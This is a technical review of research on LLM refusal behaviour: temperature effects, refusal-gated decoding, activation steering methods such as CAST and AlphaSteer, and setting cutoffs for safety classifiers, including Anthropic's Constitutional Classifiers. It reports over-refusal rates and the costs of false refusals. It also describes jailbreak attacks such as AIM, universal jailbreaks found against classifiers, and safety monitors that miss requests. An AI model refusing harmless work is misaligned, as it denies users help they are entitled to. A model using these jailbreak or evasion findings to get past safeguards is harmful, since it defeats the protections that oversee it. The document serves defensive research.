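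The rate of full compliance with harmful requests was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0%, even though refusals were less stable at that temperature. Larsen notes that the low rate may only reflect less coherent replies.

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) found a modest benefit from low temperature. Gemma 3N E4B, a small Google model, answered each prompt 100 times at each temperature. It failed, mostly by not refusing or by giving harmful content, in 7.6% of replies at T = 1, 6.8% at T = 0.7 and 5.5% at T = 0. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 therefore removed a little over a quarter of the failures.

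The failures that remain at T = 0 mostly recur when the same prompt is rerun, as the two-option example predicts. Broadwater also ran about 225 prompts three times each at T = 0 on four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. Of the prompt-model pairs, 81.7% never failed, and the overall failure rate was 14.4%, so the pairs that failed at least once must have failed in nearly four out of five runs on average.

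### Is low temperature a form of caution?

Both studies used prompts meant to test refusal of harmful requests, so they can't show whether a lower temperature also increases false refusals. If temperature worked like the threshold in signal detection theory, lowering it would change the model's criterion for refusing but not its ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

Cacioli tested that idea by having three models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each, answer 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2. Temperature affected both whether a model gave its correct answers a higher probability than its wrong ones and where the cutoff between confident and unconfident answers lay.

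When the temperature rose from T = 0.1 to T = 2, the area under the ROC curve increased by 0.07 to 0.15. This area is the chance that a random correct answer has a higher probability than a random wrong one. The criterion for counting an answer as confident also became less liberal, so fewer answers, correct or wrong, met it.

Higher temperatures made right and wrong answers easier to separate by spreading out the probabilities, but they also made the answers less accurate. In one case, accuracy fell from 59% to 34%. These results concern factual answers, so they don't predict whether refusal rates will rise or fall, but they show that temperature affects more than caution.

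*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence on refusals. It reports results for seven open-weight models on 1,300 prompts that a model should refuse and 1,350 that it should answer, with greedy decoding and at T = 2. The table shows three of the models on WildJailbreak, the largest of the three prompt sets, with d' and c calculated from the published rates. Each cell gives the value at T = 2, then with greedy decoding.

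| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts not answered | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.2% → 75.6% | 5.2% → 6.0% | 2.25 → 2.25 | 0.50 → 0.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.9% → 73.7% | 7.0% → 5.8% | 2.05 → 2.21 | 0.45 → 0.47 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 78.6% → 85.0% | 10.3% → 11.7% | 2.06 → 2.23 | 0.24 → 0.08 |

For Qwen, greedy decoding only lowered the criterion, so the model refused more harmful and harmless requests alike. For Llama it mainly improved discrimination, and for Gemma it did both. At these rates, in a million requests of which 1,000 were harmful, Qwen would correctly refuse 24 more and wrongly refuse about 8,000 more, while Llama would correctly refuse 18 more and wrongly refuse about 12,000 fewer. Part of Llama's gain may come from better coherence, because a garbled reply to a harmless prompt counts as unanswered.

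The other results are similarly mixed. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and prompt set, the model refused more harmful prompts with greedy decoding than at T = 2. It answered fewer harmless prompts in 11 combinations and more in 10. A developer can therefore expect a model to refuse somewhat more harmful requests at a low temperature than at a very high one, but needs to test the particular model to learn whether it will answer more or fewer harmless ones.

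The benefit is also smaller at ordinary temperatures. At T = 1, the models refused 94.0% to 99.7% of the prompts they refused under greedy decoding, depending on the model and prompt set. At T = 2, the range was 84.0% to 97.9%. Most of the loss in refusals comes from raising the temperature far above 1, which developers do mainly for variety.

### Lowering the temperature only for refusals

Howard and colleagues designed refusal-gated decoding for developers who want that variety without losing refusals. It uses greedy decoding for requests that the model would refuse greedily and the chosen high temperature for the rest:

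1. The model processes the prompt once and stores the intermediate results for reuse.
2. It starts a reply with greedy decoding. After each of the first three tokens, the software checks whether the text could still be the start of a known refusal. "I" could still become "I cannot", but "Sure" could not.
3. If the text no longer fits any known refusal, the software discards it and samples a fresh reply to the original prompt at the high temperature.
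4. If the text still fits after three tokens, greedy decoding continues. The user receives the greedy reply if it fits to the end or to the length limit, which was 128 tokens in the experiments. If it stops fitting before then, the software discards it and samples a fresh reply.

No discarded text enters a sampled reply, so those replies have exactly the probabilities they would have had under ordinary sampling.

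A short probe is usually enough because refusals tend to begin the same way. On harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, 87 of Qwen2.5's 91 greedy refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". The list of known openings combines common phrases with 2 to 20 phrases learned from each model's own refusals. Howard and colleagues kept a learned phrase only if at least 98% of the training replies that began with it were refusals.

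At T = 2, ordinary sampling preserved 91.9% of the models' greedy refusals on average, and refusal-gated decoding preserved 98.3%. For requests that the models did not refuse, it added 2.2% to 4.3% to the median delay. Generating a complete greedy reply first preserved just as many refusals but nearly doubled the delay. At least 98.1% of the requests that the models answered greedily kept normal high-temperature sampling. (The figures for delay and for normal sampling cover T = 1, 1.5 and 2 together.)

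A variant reads the model's internal activations before the reply begins and skips the probe when they clearly indicate an answer. This cut the added delay to 0.5% or less, but the measurements for six of the seven models exclude the time spent reading the activations.

The probe misses refusals that begin in unusual ways, such as by deflecting the question. With Qwen2.5, it missed about 20% of greedy refusals and sent those prompts to ordinary sampling. Most of those prompts still got a refusal, so the model lost only 4.3% of its greedy refusals.

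An alternative is to screen prompts with a classifier and use greedy decoding for those it flags as harmful. Two of the three screens Howard and colleagues tested preserved about as many refusals as the probe did, but they also flagged many requests the model would have answered. On JailbreakBench, where each harmful prompt has a harmless counterpart on a similar subject, one screen sent up to 77% of such requests to greedy decoding.

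Those requests got the model's greedy reply, which was usually an answer rather than a refusal, so the main loss was variety. The same two screens led to fewer refusals of harmless prompts than refusal-gated decoding did in nearly every combination of model and prompt set.

Refusal-gated decoding does worse here because it keeps the model's greedy decision even when that decision is wrong. In the earlier example, a model refuses a harmless request 60% of the time at T = 1. It would refuse about 55% of the time with ordinary sampling at T = 2, but every time with the gate. Requests that pass the gate still go through random sampling, so the model occasionally refuses some of those too.

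Compared with ordinary sampling at T = 2, refusal-gated decoding raised the refusal rate on harmful prompts by 0.4 to 10.9 percentage points and lowered the answer rate on harmless prompts by 0.2 to 8.1 points. The largest drop in the answer rate was for Gemma-4-E4B on JailbreakBench, where the refusal rate on harmful prompts rose by only 2.7 points. If a model refuses the wrong prompts under greedy decoding, preserving those refusals can do more harm than good. The method also adds no protection against harmful requests that the model answers under greedy decoding.

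This makes refusal-gated decoding an unusual form of input-conditional caution. It adjusts the temperature to each request by predicting whether the model would refuse, without separately judging whether it should. Better safety training would also improve the gated system's refusals, because the system reproduces the model's own.

### What a low temperature costs

A uniformly low temperature reduces variety in every reply, including the great majority that carry no risk. Suppose a model starting a story at T = 1 chooses among four names for its heroine with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. At T = 0.5, the probability of the first name rises to 53% and that of the last falls to 3%. Near T = 0, the heroine has the same name in every story, and later word choices lose variety in the same way.

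Howard and colleagues cite earlier work on two uses that suffer at low temperatures. Open-ended writing becomes bland or repetitive. Some reasoning methods also suffer because they have a model solve a problem several times and combine the results, which doesn't help if every attempt is the same. Howard and colleagues don't measure these effects, so we can't tell from their results how much variety is worth giving up for a given number of preserved refusals.

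High temperatures can also garble a model's output. With its default sampling settings, Llama-3.1-8B produced garbled text in 70.5% of replies at T = 1.5 and in nearly all of them at T = 2. Howard and colleagues had to switch that model to a sampling method that discards unlikely tokens more aggressively. A developer who doesn't need unusually varied output can avoid both the garbling and most of the lost refusals by staying at T = 1 or below.

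Customers of the large AI companies often can't lower the temperature. Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 return an error for any temperature other than the default, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature setting only when its reasoning is off, according to OpenAI documentation quoted in the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 not working with reusable prompts in responses api*. In these cases the company sets the temperature for everyone, and a customer who wants more caution has to get it some other way.

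## Can a push towards refusal be applied only to harmful requests?

Activation steering alters a model's internal state while it processes a request, whereas a system prompt changes what the model reads and temperature changes how the software picks words from the model's output. Steering requires no retraining, but it does require access to the internal state. Developers and anyone running an open-weight model have this access, but customers who use a model only through a company's interface do not.

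When developers apply a refusal-favouring vector to every request, many models refuse nearly everything. Since 2024, researchers have built versions that act only when the model's internal state suggests that a request is harmful. These versions are good at telling plainly harmful requests from plainly harmless ones, but they are less reliable when a harmless request resembles a harmful one or is of a kind missing from the examples used to build them.

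### Adding a refusal vector

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer represents each token as a list of numbers called activations (4,096 of them in Llama-3-8B). To find a direction that corresponds to refusal, researchers run the model on two contrasting sets of text. The simplest method averages the activations for prompts the model refuses and for prompts it answers, then subtracts the second average from the first.

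In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) used a variant of this method. They combined 100 everyday instructions, such as "Explain dark matter", with 100 typical openings of refusals or compliant replies to make 10,000 contrasting pairs, then extracted the direction along which the activations varied most. Because both halves of a pair contain the same instruction, the vector reflects the difference between refusing and answering, not the subject of the request.

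At a chosen layer, the software then makes one change:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the model's activations, v is the refusal vector and α is the strength of the push. Neither v nor α depends on the request, so α is a global setting.

In Lee and colleagues' tests, this uniform push raised the refusal rate of the model Hermes 2 Pro from 19.3% to 98.0% on harmful prompts and from 1.0% to 91.8% on harmless ones. On these figures, discriminability (d') fell from about 1.5 to 0.7. The push therefore lowered the criterion and also removed much of the model's distinction between the two groups. Dong and colleagues found d' roughly unchanged when they steered decisions about tool calls, so the damage probably depends on the task and on how strong the push is.

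Steering can also make answers worse. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen et al., 2025) added a refusal vector to every request sent to Gemma-2-9B. The model then resisted 99% of jailbreak attempts but answered only 6% of XSTest's safe prompts, down from 82%. Its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell from 79% to zero. With Qwen2.5-7B, the maths score fell from 96% to 1%, although the model still answered 72% of the safe XSTest prompts. Increased caution alone would not explain why performance suffered more on ordinary maths than on safe prompts written to look dangerous.

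Choosing a moderate α does not remove the trade-off. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, steered models at a range of strengths and found that refusals of harmful and benign prompts rose together until both approached 100%. They deliberately used a hard test, in which the unsteered model had wrongly refused half of the benign prompts and wrongly answered half of the harmful ones. The results therefore don't show how many ordinary users a given α would affect.

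Developers also have to find a suitable α for each model. Joad and colleagues used 100 for Gemma-2-9B and 2.5 for Llama-3-8B. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), a vector made a Gemma model refuse about 34% of jailbreaks at a strength of 10. GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model, refused 53% at a strength of 400. However, its replies to benign prompts failed a qualitative check, so the experiment gives no usable false-refusal rate. These strengths are not on a common scale, partly because activations are much larger in some models than in others.

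### A switch inside the model

Lee and colleagues' main contribution was conditional activation steering (CAST), which adds the refusal vector only if the activations pass a test. It works in four steps:

1. Before deployment, the developer runs the model on harmful and harmless prompts and extracts a condition vector c, which captures the difference between them. Lee and colleagues used 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts and as many harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions.
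2. When a request arrives, the software reads the activations h at one layer and measures how closely they align with c.
3. It compares this similarity with a threshold θ.
4. If the similarity falls on the harmful side of θ, the software adds αv while the model writes every token of its reply. Otherwise it adds nothing.

The update becomes h' = h + f·α·v, where f is 1 or 0. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between h and its projection onto c, which equals |h·c| / (|h||c|) in the basic version. In practice, Lee and colleagues also apply a smoothing function to the projection. Harmful prompts can lie above or below the threshold, depending on the model and the layer. For Hermes 2 Pro, f was 1 when the similarity at layer 7 was below 0.048.

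The next table shows refusal rates for four of the seven models tested, on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones. Each cell lists the rate for harmful prompts first.

| Model | No steering | Vector on every request | Vector with the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 (1.8B) | 45.8%, 0.0% | 100.0%, 96.4% | 90.7%, 2.2% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3%, 1.0% | 98.0%, 91.8% | 83.3%, 2.4% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1%, 5.2% | 93.3%, 89.6% | 86.2%, 6.0% |
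| Zephyr Beta | 35.8%, 0.2% | 99.3%, 94.8% | 88.2%, 6.8% |

The switch raised d' from about 1.5 to 2.9 for Hermes and from 1.7 to 2.6 for OLMo. These models evidently contained information about harm that had not been affecting their refusals. For Zephyr and two models not shown, d' rose by only about 0.2, so the switch mostly lowered the criterion. Zephyr's starting d' is uncertain, however, because it depends on a single refusal among the 500 harmless prompts.

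Suppose again that 1,000 of a million requests are harmful. At the rates in the table, the uniform vector would make Hermes refuse 787 more harmful requests and about 907,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 1,150 extra false refusals for each additional harmful request refused. With the switch, it would refuse 640 more harmful requests and about 14,000 more harmless ones, or about 22 for each.

CAST in effect builds a classifier into the model, and the classifier's cutoff, the threshold θ, is itself a global number. Lee and colleagues chose it by grid search over thresholds, layers and directions of comparison, keeping the combination with the best F1 score, which balances missed harmful prompts against false alarms. But half of the training prompts were harmful, so this threshold does not suit real traffic, where harmful prompts are much rarer. The threshold also does not carry over between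 models. Useful values lay between 0 and 0.1 for Hermes and between 0.4 and 0.6 for Zephyr.

The harmless test prompts were also easy to recognise. They came from Alpaca, like the harmless training examples, and included requests such as naming two countries that use the euro. Lee and colleagues' experiments suggest that categories are harder to separate when their prompts are more similar in meaning. The researchers built switches that made a model refuse everything outside one category. The switch for hate speech worked better than the one for legal opinions, whose prompts were more similar to those in other categories.

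When Sheng and colleagues later applied CAST to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, all three models scored zero on two sets of maths problems. They traced Llama's failure to the switch, where most maths problems had similarity scores on the harmful side of the threshold. Llama still answered 90% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 92.4% without steering, so a standard test of over-refusal would not have revealed the problem. A developer might avoid it by including maths among the harmless examples, but only if they knew maths was at risk.

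The switch can also fail to turn on. AIM is a jailbreak prompt that tells the model to disregard ethics. Qwen2.5-7B resisted it 25% of the time, both with and without CAST.

### A learned map instead of a switch

AlphaSteer replaces the yes-or-no test with a matrix that computes a separate push for each request. Sheng and colleagues designed the matrix to produce almost no push for benign requests and the full refusal vector for malicious ones.

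In a simplified example, activations consist of three numbers, and the third is always 0 for benign requests. A map that uses only the third number leaves every benign request unchanged. If the third number is usually 2 for malicious requests, the developer can scale the map so that a 2 produces the full refusal vector. A request whose third number is 1 then receives half the push, whereas CAST would apply either the full push or none.

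Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so the construction takes more work:

1. Sheng and colleagues recorded the activations of about 14,000 benign prompts, mostly everyday instructions.
2. They found the directions that these activations hardly use, known as the null space. A matrix P keeps only the part of an activation that lies along those directions, so Ph is close to zero for a benign request.
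3. They recorded the activations of 2,000 malicious prompts and fitted a second matrix W, so that WPh came as close as possible to the refusal vector for those prompts.
4. When the model is in use, the software applies h' = h + αWPh.

They tested the method on seven kinds of jailbreak absent from the training data. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B, with the first column averaged over the seven attacks. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers a reply over the unsteered model's, so 50% means no change.

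| Method | Jailbreaks resisted | Safe XSTest prompts answered | GSM8K maths score | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 49% | 92.4% | 81% | 50.0% |
| Vector on every request | 100% | 4.0% | 65% | 10.4% |
| CAST | 83% | 90.0% | 0% | 31.1% |
| AlphaSteer | 93% | 91.2% | 84% | 48.1% |

AlphaSteer kept nearly all of the model's ability while stopping most attacks. The other two models showed the same pattern, resisting 97% to 98% of jailbreaks. With AlphaSteer, the three models each answered three to seven fewer of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest. When attackers could see how AlphaSteer worked and optimised their prompts against it, it still resisted 95.5% of attacks, compared with 79.5% for the uniform vector.

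The method still has global settings. No direction is completely unused by 14,000 varied prompts, so the developer must decide what share of directions, starting with the least used, to treat as unused. Sheng and colleagues chose 60%. Raising this to 99% increased the share of jailbreaks resisted from 93% to 99%, but reduced the share of safe XSTest prompts answered from 91.2% to 78.0% and the GSM8K score from 84% to 33%.

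AlphaSteer's protection also depends on the steering strength α. Against one attack that flips the characters in a request, it succeeded 2% of the time at α = 0.4, 49% at 0.45 and 99% at 0.5. A developer who tuned α on easier attacks could have stopped at a value that gave almost no protection against this one.

The map also works better when the benign examples cover a wider range of harmless requests. With 3,000 benign prompts instead of 14,000, the model's average score on XSTest, AlpacaEval and two maths tests fell from 67 to 53, with no loss of protection against jailbreaks. With fewer examples, more harmless requests use directions that the map treats as possible signs of harm. But the examples don't have to include every subject. Removing all the maths prompts left Llama's GSM8K score at 84%, because other benign prompts used most of the same directions.

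### Can a different refusal vector avoid the problem?

Models refuse for many reasons besides safety. If each reason had its own direction, a developer could push only towards safety refusals, which might leave other requests unaffected.

Joad and colleagues extracted vectors for 11 types of refusal and non-compliance, including refusals of harmful requests, of tasks beyond the model's abilities and of questions with missing information. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). But pushing the model along any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between correct and false refusals. The choice of vector mainly changed how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for missing context.

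*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared two reasons for refusal more closely, using 213 sets of four matched questions. In the paper's example, the questions ask for the phone numbers of a character in a novel, a named neighbour, the Library of Congress and the management office of an apartment building. A model should refuse the first because the answer doesn't exist and the second because answering would invade the neighbour's privacy. It should answer the other two.

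The directions for knowledge refusals and safety refusals had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. This is higher than most of Joad and colleagues' figures, probably because the questions were matched by topic and because Son and colleagues reported the layer with the highest similarity. The two kinds of refusal separated clearly only in the final layers, where activations for knowledge refusals aligned with words about uncertainty and those for safety refusals aligned with words such as "illegal" and "privacy".

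The overlap was also lopsided. A simple classifier trained to tell the safety refusals from their harmless counterparts picked out the unanswerable questions with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on the unanswerable questions did little better than chance on the safety ones, at 58% to 63%.

When Son and colleagues added either direction to the harmless questions, the models generally refused more questions of both kinds. The effect was strongest in their version of Llama, moderate in Qwen and weak in Gemma. A developer who steers a model towards safety refusals should therefore check whether it has started to decline factual questions that it can answer. Son and colleagues kept only sets on which all six of their models refused and answered as intended, so these results come from clear cases. Borderline requests may be harder to separate.

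Choosing a different vector does little to help decide which requests to refuse. CAST and AlphaSteer are selective because the push is controlled by a test in CAST and by a learned map in AlphaSteer.

### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

Average scores can hide false refusals concentrated around particular harmful requests. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tested four methods for such clusters: uniform steering, CAST, AlphaSteer and AdaSteer, which adjusts the push according to a signal of harmfulness. For each of four models, the tests started with 50 harmful prompts that the model had answered.

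A language model then generated 29 neighbours for each prompt. Nineteen kept the harmful purpose but changed the wording, for instance through paraphrase, translation or spelling mistakes. Five kept the structure of the request but gave it a benign purpose, and five reused its dangerous words in a benign or informational question. A good intervention would make the model refuse the original prompt and its 19 harmful neighbours but still answer the other ten.

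Canesse and colleagues found that steering could strongly suppress the harmful variants but also cause severe false refusals of similar harmless ones, even when the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed. A developer who checked only jailbreaks and general ability could therefore conclude that an intervention was selective when it had blocked a whole range of similar but legitimate questions.

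Conditional steering looks worse here than AlphaSteer's small losses on XSTest suggest. One likely reason is that many XSTest prompts use a dangerous word in an obviously innocent sense, whereas the PatchBench neighbours are built around requests that the particular model had already handled wrongly. On such requests, the model's activations may separate harmful from harmless purposes poorly.

Even better steering could not separate dual-use requests with identical wording, because identical conversations produce identical activations.

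### Models that reason before they answer

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters that answer directly. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to correct the effect of a push or to recognize that a request is harmful.

*TrustMI* (2026) measured how uniform steering affected Qwen3.5-9B's performance with and without reasoning. The steering vector changed how much the model trusted its user, and lower trust led to more refusals of harmful tasks. The test, AgentHarm, pairs harmful tasks for AI agents with similar benign ones. As steering towards distrust increased from strength 0 to 2, the score on benign tasks fell from 68.6% to 54.0% without reasoning, but only from 73.7% to 68.7% with it. Steering still affected how the model handled harmful tasks. The reasoning itself was not steered, which may have helped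 the model keep more of its ability. The benign score measures how well the model did each task, so it does not separate false refusals from poor work.

Reasoning also complicates the choice of where to read and steer the activations. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that chains of reasoning disrupt simple steering of refusal, and it extracts one vector at the end of the user's instruction and another at the end of the model's reasoning. CAST checks its condition only once, when the model reads the prompt, so it doesn't steer the model towards refusal if a harmful purpose becomes apparent only during the reasoning. Sheng and colleagues say AlphaSteer's effect on large reasoning models is unknown.

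## Where should a safety classifier's cutoff sit?

Conditional steering depends on a test inside the model. A developer can also put the test in a separate classifier, then replace the classifier or move its cutoff without retraining the main model.

The cutoff should sit where catching one more harmful request is no longer worth blocking the extra harmless ones. A better classifier can catch the same share of harmful requests while blocking fewer harmless ones. Anthropic cut refusals from about 44% of traffic with a prototype to 0.05% with its 2026 system. In its tests, the later designs were also harder to defeat, so a looser cutoff can't fully explain the drop.

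### Prompts, replies and whole exchanges

An input classifier scores the user's prompt before the model answers. It can stop an exchange before any harmful text appears, but it has to predict from the prompt what the answer would contain.

As the model writes a reply, an output classifier estimates after each token how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. The software stops the reply as soon as an estimate passes the cutoff, so one mistakenly high estimate can interrupt a harmless answer. The user keeps whatever text appeared before the stop. Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues simulated this process in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) on 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts and found that the system stopped too late in 1.17% of cases.

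An exchange classifier scores the prompt first, then each part of the reply together with the prompt. This helps because the same reply can be harmless after one prompt and dangerous after another.

Anthropic trains all three kinds on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden content included purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted content included high-school chemistry and common medications. Adding examples of permitted content improved robustness by more than 40%. A classifier that recognises harmless chemistry can use a stricter cutoff without blocking it.

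### Ways to choose a cutoff

A stricter cutoff blocks more requests only if some score between the old cutoff and the new one. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports tests of one prompt filter at a range of cutoffs. Most AdvBench prompts had very high harmfulness scores, so the share that got an answer stayed low across a wide range. For XSTest's unsafe prompts, that share rose substantially as the cutoff became more permissive. A developer who tested only on AdvBench might conclude that a looser cutoff would let through few additional unsafe prompts.

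*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes two ways to set a cutoff from labelled examples. One maximises the Youden index, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. This method ignores how rare harmful requests are and how bad each error is. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, it minimises the expected loss only when a missed harm is 999 times as bad as a false refusal. If one in 100,000 is harmful, a missed harm would have to be about 100,000 times as bad.

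The other method sets the cutoff at the lowest score of any known harmful example, so the classifier misses none of them. A single unusual or mislabelled example can then determine the cutoff for everyone, and new harmful examples may still score below it.

A third method is to limit false positives and catch as many attacks as possible within that limit. Anthropic used it in 2025, testing combinations of input and output cutoffs and keeping the pair that blocked the most jailbreaks under three constraints. The classifiers could raise the refusal rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on WildChat's longer conversations and 5 points on OR-Bench, and the system could refuse at most 5% of WildChat's single-turn queries. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) proposes a similar method for biology assistants, with an explicit budget for legitimate access. Such a limit makes the burden on harmless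 users visible, but someone still has to judge how much of a burden to allow.

The choice of harmful test requests matters too, because a classifier adds no protection when it blocks something the model would have refused anyway. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) compares how often four such classifiers caught harmful requests that the main model refused and those it answered. In one set of tests, they caught the refused requests 1.13 to 1.88 times as often as the answered ones, depending on the type of harm. A developer who wants to know how much protection a cutoff adds should therefore test it on harmful requests that the model would answer.

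### Why fractions of a percent matter

Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day. Blocking 44% of them would affect 44 million, raising the block rate by 0.38 percentage points would affect an additional 380,000, and blocking 0.05% would affect 50,000. If one conversation in 100,000 sought help with a weapon, only 1,000 would be harmful. Even if a classifier that blocked 0.05% of conversations caught all 1,000, 98% of its blocks would be false refusals.

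### Anthropic's first classifiers

The prototype of Constitutional Classifiers used an input classifier and an output classifier, both built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they protected. Anthropic prioritized robustness when choosing the cutoffs, so the system refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to defeat it. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to all the test questions. This was weak evidence about usable systems, since few customers would accept one that refused nearly half of all requests.

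Anthropic then improved its training method and applied it to the same constitution. The refusal rate fell to about 1.74%, and fewer attacks succeeded in a sample of the earlier attempts. Since both error rates fell, the new classifiers must have been better at telling harmful from harmless text. The comparison favours the new classifiers somewhat, because the participants had designed their attacks against the prototype.

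The best-known figures come from a narrower version that covered only chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's announcement of the 2025 system, this version cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. It increased compute use by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. That increase, about 19 conversations, was not statistically significant. During a week-long public demonstration with more than 300,000 chats, four participants got detailed answers to all eight test questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

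The overall rate understates the effect on people who ask about chemistry. In 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, the classifiers blocked 3.4% on top of the 3.6% that the model itself refused, an increase about nine times the one in general traffic. The classifiers also wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU and 26% of those in GPQA, which is much harder. At the same level of robustness, larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the small ones knew too little chemistry.

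### A loose cutoff followed by a strict one

Cunningham and colleagues' 2026 system uses two cutoffs, and only the second leads to a refusal:

1. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 processes the prompt and writes its reply, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of the model's activations at each token. The model has already produced these activations, so the probe costs almost nothing. For a model with 27 billion parameters, it would need about one 20,000th of the arithmetic of a separate classifier with 4 billion.
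2. The software keeps a running average of the probe's scores, so that one odd token doesn't raise an alarm.
3. If the average passes the first cutoff, the software sends the exchange to a more expensive exchange classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. This happens to about 5.5% of traffic.
4. The software combines the two scores as z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.
5. If the combined score passes the second cutoff, the system refuses. This happens to 0.05% of traffic, so more than 99% of the escalated exchanges continue normally.

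The first cutoff can be loose because escalation doesn't by itself cause a refusal. It also needs to be loose because the second classifier never examines a harmful exchange that the probe misses. Suppose the probe had a d' of 3.5. If it refused requests on its own at a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, it would catch about 58% of harmful ones. If it instead escalated requests at a false-alarm rate of 5.5%, it would send about 97% of harmful ones to the second classifier.

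Combining the scores helps because the probe and the external classifier tend to make different mistakes. In tests on jailbreak attempts, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores were less correlated with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores were with each other. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers, which makes it better suited to escalating requests than to refusing them.

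The probe replaced the first stage of an earlier cascade, in which a small classifier examined every exchange and sent about 10% of them to a larger one. The small classifier used a third as much compute as the large one, so the average exchange took 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of a check by the large classifier. The probe uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of exchanges, which lowers the average to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the earlier figure. This matches the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

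The table compares their four designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
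| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then combined score | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing power is the clearest result, and the evidence on robustness is weaker. Attackers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the cascade's rate they would have found between one and two, so this doesn't show that the final system is stronger. The evidence for the three newer designs as a group is better. Attackers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the first design's rate. But Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between rounds, and the designs protected different Claude models. Experts outside the reward programme also found universal jailbreaks for the cascade that had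 no probe.

The final system refuses up to 140 more queries per million than the two designs before it. Anthropic evidently accepted this in exchange for the lower running cost.

### Why the earlier system has two refusal rates

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% rate as an 87% drop from the original system. That calculation uses the 0.38% from 2025, which measures something different from the 0.073% that the table gives for the older design.

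The 0.38% is the increase in refusals across 5,000 sampled conversations when Anthropic added classifiers for chemical weapons. The 0.073% is the share of live queries that a later reconstruction of the design refused in its first week after deployment. The reconstruction also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and its developers had set the cutoffs to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. A conversation can contain many queries, so a rate per conversation will tend to be higher than a rate per query. Cunningham and colleagues don't say how much each difference contributes to the gap, and chance may account for part of it because the 0.38% is based on few refusals.

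The two figures in the table are more comparable with each other, and the drop between them is about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. But even these may cover different periods, since Cunningham and colleagues also say the 0.05% comes from a month of shadow deployment.

### One cutoff or several?

A system that refuses when the probability of harm exceeds L_b / (L_b + L_h) needs only one cutoff if the losses are the same for every request and the classifier's score is an accurate probability that reflects everything the system knows. It would still refuse requests on dangerous subjects more often, because more of them would have high scores.

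Losses vary by subject, so developers often run separate classifiers for the most dangerous subjects, as Anthropic does for weapons. OpenAI first checks whether a conversation is about a high-harm subject such as biology, and if it is, runs a second classifier that uses more compute.

A second reason for several cutoffs is that a score based on text leaves out who is asking. Let r be the number of times more typical a text is of harmful requests than of harmless ones, and let π be the share of harmful requests from a given group of users. The rule then becomes: refuse when

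r > (L_b / L_h) × (1 − π) / π

Suppose a missed harm is 1,000 times as bad as a false refusal. If one in 1,000 requests from anonymous users is harmful, the cutoff for r is about 1. If only one in 100,000 requests from verified researchers is harmful, the cutoff for them is about 100. The system could then block a request from an anonymous user and answer an identical one from a verified researcher. Both cutoffs correspond to the same probability of harm, so the system applies the same standard to both groups, using better information about each request.

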